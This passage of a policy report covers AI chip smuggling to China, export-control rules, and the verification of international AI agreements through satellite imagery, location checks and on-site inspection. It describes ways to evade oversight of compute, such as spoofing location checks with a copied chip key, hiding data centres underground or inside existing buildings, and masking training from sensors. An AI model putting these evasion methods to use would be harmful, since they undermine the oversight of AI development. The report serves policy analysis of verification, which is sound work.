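Other published estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025 started from that figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for its own market estimate. CNAS (2025) also describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although the report calls this data patchy and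 probably unreliable.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, but two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as shipment through a third port.

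### Large buyers can divert chips too

Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and both involve very large buyers. In the larger one, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). They allege that Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to another company, which passed many of them on to China. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025.

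Prosecutors allege that the intermediary had nowhere to store or use so many servers. If so, an inspector visiting its premises could have seen that something was wrong. The case therefore supports auditing large sites, but it also shows that a single large order does not mean there is a single large data centre to audit.

The second case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown publicly that they went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did.

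The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the inquiry later moved to the Justice Department. No charges had been made public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, with what the lawyer said was a senior official's permission. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

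The Megaspeed case is probably the best evidence that concentrating chips at a few sites helps auditors. The discrepancy came to light because the company's chips were supposed to be at a handful of known sites, where someone could count them. But the chips had already gone missing by the time they were counted, and after a year or more, investigators have not established where they are.

Other cases are much smaller. In one that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China through a company called Hao Global. Another involved 400 older A100 chips. Small cases may be more common than the list suggests, because journalists and prosecutors are more likely to notice a billion-dollar scheme than a sale of 200 chips.

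Large orders attract more scrutiny from suppliers. One broker's $120 million order was big enough for Nvidia to require an on-site inspection, but the purpose was to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips among alleged diversions, so an inspection does little for export control if the inspectors have a different purpose.

BIS, the American bureau that enforces the controls, had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, and they covered every kind of controlled good. A dozen people could visit a few gigawatt-scale campuses several times a year, but not hundreds of small buyers across South-East Asia.

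### The plans for China's western deserts

According to Fortune, Bloomberg found in 2025 that Chinese companies were aiming to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres across the country's western deserts. Bloomberg drew on documents such as investment approvals and tenders. If each chip were as fast as an H100, their combined computing power would equal about a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

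The figure counts planned chips, and nobody has published a confirmed number for those installed. The documents are good evidence that companies wanted Nvidia chips and believed they could get them, but they are weak evidence that the companies obtained any. Investigators can also use them to decide where to look. Local governments in western China had reasons to approve ambitious projects, and many of the data centres they did build stood half empty.

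Policy has since changed in both countries. China told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, which gave some of these projects a reason to drop Nvidia. In January 2026 the United States began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie lists conditions including enough supply for American buyers, testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. An inspector who found H200s at a desert site would now need their serial numbers and licences to tell whether they had been smuggled.

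Published siting plans may also become less informative once investigators use them, because a company that sees its tender reported in the press can leave the chip model out of the next one.

### Which buyers needed a licence?

Some chips reached Chinese companies abroad because exporters disagreed about what the rules required. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany.

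In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new section that also contained a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it did not clearly explain what would happen to the older requirement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered the question more than a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance confirms that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States. For other buyers, BIS was enforcing the requirement only for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 adds that this excluded countries that are also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6.

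A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the episode "a HUGE problem" because it had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* cites one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips were involved.

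BIS has the better reading of the law, since the requirement was older than the rule BIS had stopped enforcing. But if sellers acted on the opposite reading for a year, the control did not work. If the source's unconfirmed estimate is right, the confusion may have mattered about as much as smuggling. A Blackwell B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would equal about 450,000 H100s.

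The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived, since it allowed genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to keep using and servicing them until further notice. Auditing would not have helped, because an inspector could have found every chip in the right building and still not known whether BIS meant to enforce the licence requirement.

### Renting chips in South-East Asia

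A Chinese company can also train a model on chips it rents in Malaysia, Singapore or Japan. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, as long as the customer was not on an American blacklist and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

In the deal described earlier, Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, Tencent could use them to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under three months, and an auditor who visited the data centre during the run would find no chips missing.

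Concentrating chips at a few large sites both helps and hinders efforts to stop restricted customers from renting them. Officials have fewer operators to question, and a large operator can afford staff to check its customers. But a big customer is harder to notice at a very large site. One that rents 34,000 H100-equivalents would stand out at a site with 40,000, but would take up only about a seventh of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE's first two buildings. A large site can also serve a restricted customer without any visible change to the building. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its existing policies without requiring providers to identify their customers.

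The November 2026 rule on remote access partly achieves this. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country indirectly owns or controls them. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for data centres with large Chinese customers, but makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The exception could be hard to enforce, because the same chips can also train language models and the data centre's operator may not know exactly what a customer is running.

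The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian start-up will therefore need a licence for chips that Microsoft can bring in without one.

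This exemption will probably concentrate chips among a few American operators. The US government gets reports on what they import and can give them orders directly. The exemption disadvantages local companies that want to own their data centres, including those with no connection to China.

BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. This pressures host states to watch their own data centres, though the threat will be more credible against Malaysia than against a country that Washington needs for other reasons.

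The rule took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A later administration could withdraw it as easily as the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

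Congress may therefore put limits on remote access into law. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December 2026, the leaders had not released the final text and the measure was not law.

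### When the host government changes its policy

Concentration makes exporters more vulnerable to a change in the host government's policy, because a single decision can affect many chips. The UAE could in principle seize the chips at Stargate UAE, or insist that a Chinese company be allowed to use them. If the first two buildings were full, this would affect about 253,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved to China in two years.

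Audits can't prevent this, because the host would be acting openly. Washington could stop supplying new chips and spare parts, and American companies could withdraw their staff and software. These threats are serious for a country that wants to stay near the frontier. The UAE has given no sign that it plans such a step. The threats would matter less to a government that needed the compute only once, for example to finish a training run.

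An exporting state can reduce the risk by spreading large sites across several countries. Each site would still be big enough to audit, but no single host could take most of the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit for any one second-tier country would have had this effect.

### How to check a chip's location by signal delay

If a chip could prove where it was, officials would not have to visit so many buildings. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The result sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

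maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a message and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip is at most 800 kilometres and the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A cautious auditor would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, in case part of the route was a radio link, which would raise the limit to 600 kilometres.

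The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take at least 13 milliseconds to travel there and back. The chip replied in 4 milliseconds, so it cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in mainland China. Relaying the messages through another computer could only make the reply slower.

A slow reply proves much less. If the reply took 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan or in Johor on a busy network. Officials would have to try again, use a closer server or send an inspector. The check needs more precision close to China's borders. In the far north of Thailand, about 150 kilometres from China, a server next to the data centre would have to receive a reply within one millisecond to rule out China.

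Someone could also defeat the check by extracting the chip's key and copying it to another device, which could then respond from the approved location while the chip was elsewhere. A chip that never responds may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or on a network that its owner has isolated for security. Officials would have to compare the unresponsive chips with the owner's records.

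Even a perfect location check would not reveal who was using the chip. Tencent's rented B200s would pass, because they are in Japan as declared. Chips that a host government seized and left in the same building would also pass. Location checks help with diversion, which is already easier to police when chips are concentrated at a few sites. But they also work for small buyers, since a server can send challenges to 400 of them almost as easily as to one. If location checks became standard, the enforcement case for large sites would be weaker.

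The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that the checks would free BIS from choosing between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. It says American companies could export more and investigators could concentrate on suspicious cases. The argument is persuasive for ordinary buyers in low-risk countries, but less so for large cloud companies, where customers pose the greater risk.

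### Nvidia's position and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has moved towards accepting some tracking. With White House support, it successfully lobbied to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from the 2025 defence bill. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking chips was technically doable. The chip industry was opposing the requirement at the time.

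On 30 November, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the Gain AI Act, complained, "now you're saying you're for it?"

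The requirement covers the type of company involved in the Megaspeed case. But Nvidia would monitor its own customers under terms it wrote and can change, and it loses sales when it finds a problem. A legal duty would be harder to relax and could apply to every chipmaker.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department one year from the act becoming law to require that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a week after the Supermicro indictment.

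The term covers much more than location checks by signal delay. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four options:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certificates from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks through a landmark server;
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

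Commerce could therefore carry out the act without using signal delay. Audits and certificates suit a few large sites, particularly those with American operators, while location checks suit many small ones. The department could reasonably combine the two approaches, but the committee's text leaves the choice to officials.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also thinks the deadlines are too long. Both criticisms are fair, though Commerce could order surprise visits and act before the deadline without changing the text.

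In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) described plans to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment to the Senate's defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Their chances are good, but both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it.

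Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report violations. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Insiders could reveal a false customer name or a hidden Chinese owner, which chip counts and location checks cannot detect, and large sites have more staff who might notice such violations.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until the end of 2027 to impose its requirement. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025. Recent prosecutions may have slowed the trade, but at the 2025 pace a similar number would arrive before the deadline. The committee's wording covers chips when someone exports or transfers them, so those already in foreign data centres could remain outside the system until they next change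 hands.

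## Can an undeclared data centre be found?

An undeclared data centre is one that a state has not reported to the other parties to an agreement. If a state built one with 100,000 H100-equivalents in the ordinary way, outsiders would very probably find it, because it would draw as much electricity as a city and satellites could see its cooling equipment. Outsiders could miss a disguised site with 10,000, and would have little chance of picking out one with 1,000. How much a missed site matters depends on how much training the agreement forbids.

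### Signs of a large site

Construction is hard to hide. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Sharper commercial images reveal three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres per pixel to recognise them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In hot countries such as the UAE, the substation may be indoors.

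A working data centre gives off heat, which infrared cameras can sometimes pick up, and draws nearly the same power day and night. This steady power use shows up in the grid company's records. A foreign government would need the company's help to check those records, but it can use a satellite without anyone's permission.

Many people, including chip sellers, builders and engineers, also know about a large site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists equipment suppliers' public statements and private documents as possible leads, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents.

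### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it in November 2025, when the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026 it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46% of the world total, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

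Researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases, then locate it in satellite images. They count the cooling units and fans, measure them, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they calculate IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

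The overhead allows for heat from other equipment in the building. To convert IT power into H100-equivalents, the researchers need to know the chip type, which they usually infer from what the owner has been buying. They can check their cooling estimates against permits. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

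Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Estimates for a secret site would probably be worse, since analysts wouldn't know the owner or have a permit to check their estimate against.

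The 46% is not a detection rate, because the researchers favour large sites and recent ones, and most of their leads are public. A secret site would leave fewer leads, but an intelligence agency could afford a much wider search. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, one set covering the whole of the UAE would cost around $1.3 million.

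### The record in China and the Gulf

Satellite images can show the capacity of a single campus, which China's provincial statistics leave out. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026. That is about what the world's largest AI data centre had two years earlier, according to Epoch AI, but only about 5.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known in late 2026.

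Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Researchers inferred that it was running from the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images. At another building they also looked for parked cars, and they used water vapour above cooling towers as a sign that equipment was still running. Analysts could distinguish the campus's northern zone from the two AI zones because it lacks the heavy cooling that AI chips need.

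The public record on Gulf sites is thinner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, still showed no working capacity and included only one high-resolution image, taken a year earlier. Even a famous site can therefore go a year without a new public image. The paper projected that the first 200 megawatts would be working in December 2026, based partly on a similar data centre in Ajman that was delayed by more than a year. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking company announcements against satellite images, after finding discrepancies between the two at sites in Ajman and Memphis.

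### What 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw

An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the other server hardware and the network equipment raise this to about 150 megawatts. On land, cooling and other building systems typically add 20% to 50%, for a total of 180 to 225 megawatts.

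The computers alone would use about 150 megawatts. Epoch AI compares 50 megawatts with the needs of Albany, the capital of New York State, so the computers would use about three times as much power as the city. The same power would also supply a fairly small aluminium smelter making 94,000 tonnes a year, at roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne.

The power a data centre needs depends heavily on its chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100,000 H100-equivalents need 84 megawatts of IT power, but at Horinger's they need 210. A secret Chinese site with domestic chips would draw about two and a half times as much power as an equally capable one with the best American chips, which would make it easier to find.

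### How small a site can outsiders detect?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller. The last column of the table below adds the time each site would need to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling, if nobody hides it | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
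| 10,000 | 10–15 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 megawatts | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1–0.15 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 8 years |

By one estimate, outsiders can find most data centres with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100 chips or more, provided nobody is hiding them. This limit comes from a test in which software that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to fix the limit precisely. Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they do not publish.

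Power records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which investigators could check one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses with similar power demand.

The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight years to reach the highest limit, but one with 1,000 could reach the lowest in a month. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing the highest limit, but very little in enforcing the lowest.

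### How much compute could a state hide?

Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips a secret project could have. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, though this figure depends mainly on how many owners investigators can identify. To reach the limit, a secret project would have to collect nearly all the missing chips, many of which probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

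For *Plan A*, its scenario of an agreement between the United States and China, the AI Futures Project estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. It comes from a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

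The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. This median depends heavily on the size of the world's stock when the agreement starts. Applied to the mid-2026 stock, the range would be only about 17,000 to 240,000. The median fits the range only if the world's stock has passed 100 million.

*Plan A*'s estimate also depends on strict enforcement before an agreement. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the top of *Plan A*'s range. Investigators might be able to find some of those chips, but an agreement made under the controls of 2025 would probably have begun with more missing compute than *Plan A* assumes.

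These figures measure how much a state could hide, but not for how long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is the time available to find it. *Plan A* assumes that the agreement greatly slows progress in algorithms, and faster progress would shorten that time.

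How long a site stays hidden depends on its chance of being discovered each year. If that chance were, for example, 20%, a site would have about an even chance of staying hidden for three years and an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten. Whistleblowers therefore matter even if satellites have missed the construction, because they could still expose the site in any later year. If inspectors also track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow, and they need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

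### Underground, under water or inside another building

An underground site hides the data hall and perhaps the cooling equipment, but its heat and power supply can still reveal it. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could use a mine, generate electricity off the grid and pass off the construction as mining. Spoil heaps, lorries and ventilation shafts would then have an innocent explanation.

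Disguising a data centre as a factory may be simpler, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention. Heavy industry nearby would help explain the power lines. A smelter can use several times the 150 megawatts of the earlier example, and some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500. Fences and guards would look normal on a military base, and its closed airspace keeps out drones. Satellites can still photograph the base, but a government could plausibly refuse to let foreign inspectors in.

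A state could probably hide AI chips best in an existing data centre, because analysts already expect to see cooling units, generators and a substation there. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. A state could declare such a building as ordinary cloud storage, and analysts would struggle to disprove this from satellite images. The grid company might notice higher demand, though, and inspectors could look for the chips. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as each rack draws more power.

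Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres in more detail and think they are a less likely way to cheat. Power and cooling are manageable. They calculate that releasing 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres per second would warm the surface by only about 0.3°C, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour, and engineers could not easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed.

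Building under water would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues therefore recommend watching these ships and also the yards that make pressure vessels, because a finished site could be very hard to find.

### Splitting a training run among sites

A state could also spread its chips across many sites, each too small to stand out. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would have 100,000 in total, but each site would need only 5 to 8 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

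Training a model across several sites is difficult because the sites must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different data and calculates how the model's weights should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take almost four and a half hours. If each step takes ten seconds, a site would need a connection of at least 1.6 terabits per second to keep up.

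Delay is a separate problem. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, which is tolerable if every site has a complete copy of the model and exchanges results once per step. The delay matters much more if one copy is split among sites, because the chips may have to exchange intermediate results many times within a step.

A method called DiLoCo reduces communication between sites by having each one train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their changes. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes an improved version from Google DeepMind that cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100. In the example above, that would reduce the required bandwidth to 16 gigabits per second, which a commercial fibre link can carry. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

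Public training runs over the internet have been small. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using computers on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, and Grok 4's took around 8,000 times as many. Later internet runs have been larger, but even one with 50 times the compute of INTELLECT-1 would have used less than 1% as much as Grok 4.

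These runs are a poor guide to what a government could do, because Prime Intellect combined scattered machines over ordinary connections, while a government could build twenty similar sites and link them with its own fibre. Large companies already train across neighbouring campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* gives Google's sites around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Those campuses are large and well known, so they show that splitting a run is practical at short distances, but not that anyone could do it secretly with twenty small sites.

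Using more sites also creates more chances of a leak. If each of twenty sites had a 5% chance of being exposed in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one being exposed that year would be 64%. Investigators could then follow that site's staff, suppliers and network connections to the others.

### Hubs, open tenders and dispersed sites

China's hubs make large new sites easier to find because analysts know where to look. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab. Bloomberg had reported the plan more than a year before the site could begin partial operations. But hubs also make smaller projects harder to notice, because one more building with chillers would attract less attention in the crowded Horinger cluster than on empty grassland.

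Permits and public tenders like the EU's can reveal a site's size and location before construction starts. American air-quality permits often list every backup generator. Although a government would not put a secret site through these procedures, investigators can use the records to eliminate known sites and concentrate on buildings with similar equipment but no public explanation.

Dispersal makes detection harder only if the individual sites are small. If the UAE divided its planned 5 gigawatts among ten sites, as in the earlier example, each would have 500 megawatts, about 50 times the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Putting the sites inside mountains would conceal more than dispersing them. Outsiders might still find the tunnel entrances and power lines, but they couldn't count all the cooling units, so they might not know whether a site held 30,000 H100-equivalents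 or 300,000. The threat of missile attack would also give the government a legitimate reason to keep the number of chips secret.

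## Can an agreement be verified at declared sites, and does location matter?

At a declared site, inspectors could count the AI chips and watch the doors with methods that exist today. Confirming what the chips compute is much harder, because most of the equipment for it exists only as designs or laboratory tests. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors being let in, and a site's location affects whether a government can accept that. A civilian campus that runs only AI is far easier to open to inspectors than a data centre on an army base.

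### What an agreement might limit

Governments could agree to limit how many AI chips each country has, how large a training run may be, or what developers do with finished models. To verify a limit on chips, an inspector has to count them and check that they stay where they are. To verify a limit on training, the inspector has to show that no part of a large site spent months on a forbidden run. To verify a rule that developers must test models before release, the inspector has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer later put into service.

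*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, reduces most such rules to four questions about computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months:

1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do any other large job?
4. Does the state have chips it has not declared?

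A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so an agreement needs good answers to all four. Only the last involves searching for hidden data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They consider control of monitored sites technically feasible because inspectors who cannot resolve a doubt can have the power switched off. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may well be the larger problem.

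### Equipment that watches the chips

Baker and his co-authors describe six methods, three of which use equipment. In one, the chips themselves produce the evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a certificate stating what code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets an agreed program process several parties' secret data without revealing it to any of them. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic.

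This method fails if someone breaks the chip's security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers usually can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The inspecting state may also distrust the company that made the chips.

Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices. They record a random sample of the data passing between servers, and the inspector checks whether the sample matches the declared job. Operators could add taps to existing data centres. However, neighbouring chips often communicate over proprietary links inside the hardware, so tapping everything would require manufacturers to redesign that hardware. Taps placed further from the chips capture less of the traffic, and encryption can make what they capture unreadable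 unless the operator shares its keys.

Analogue sensors measure physical effects such as power use and heat. Trusted computers re-run random segments of the site's declared work to check that it is real. The inspector estimates the site's total computing from the sensor readings and subtracts the declared work. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

The subtraction is inexact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that in theory needs 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could overstate the repetition and use the difference for something else. Suppose that inspectors can account for 95% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining 5% is the output of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which at 40% utilisation would take 58 days to perform 10^25 operations and 19 months to perform 10^26. That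 margin of error could be acceptable under a limit of 10^26 operations but far too large under a limit of 10^25.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores a finer measurement, the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws. The recordings cover training, inference and non-AI work, including training hidden inside a declared inference job. They come from a specially instrumented chip, so the method still needs testing in a working data centre whose operator is trying to deceive the inspector. Scher and Thiergart think that an operator might fool simpler measurements by running training about 20% more slowly, a delay that a government could easily accept. They suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while recording how the chips behave, and afterwards check only that the behaviour still matches.

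### Relying on people

The other three methods are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They can help with all four questions, because large AI projects involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, excluding the workers who build and maintain data centres.

A whistleblower programme can work against a hostile government only if staff can see what their employer has declared and regularly meet inspectors in person. The programme could fail if the state gave the secret work to a small, loyal and closely watched team. Interviewers might notice contradictions between employees' accounts, but employees can rehearse a story. Whistleblowing and interviews will both become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a project is doing.

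Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, but their findings are harder to use in an agreement with many members, since an agency may not be able to show its evidence without exposing a source. Smaller countries would have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

### How soon could the methods work?

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long various tools would take to design and introduce. They assumed very strong political support and had low confidence in most of the figures. Their categories do not match the six methods exactly, but the closest estimates are these:

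| Method | State of development | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Early versions exist, but may not resist a determined state | 1–4 years |
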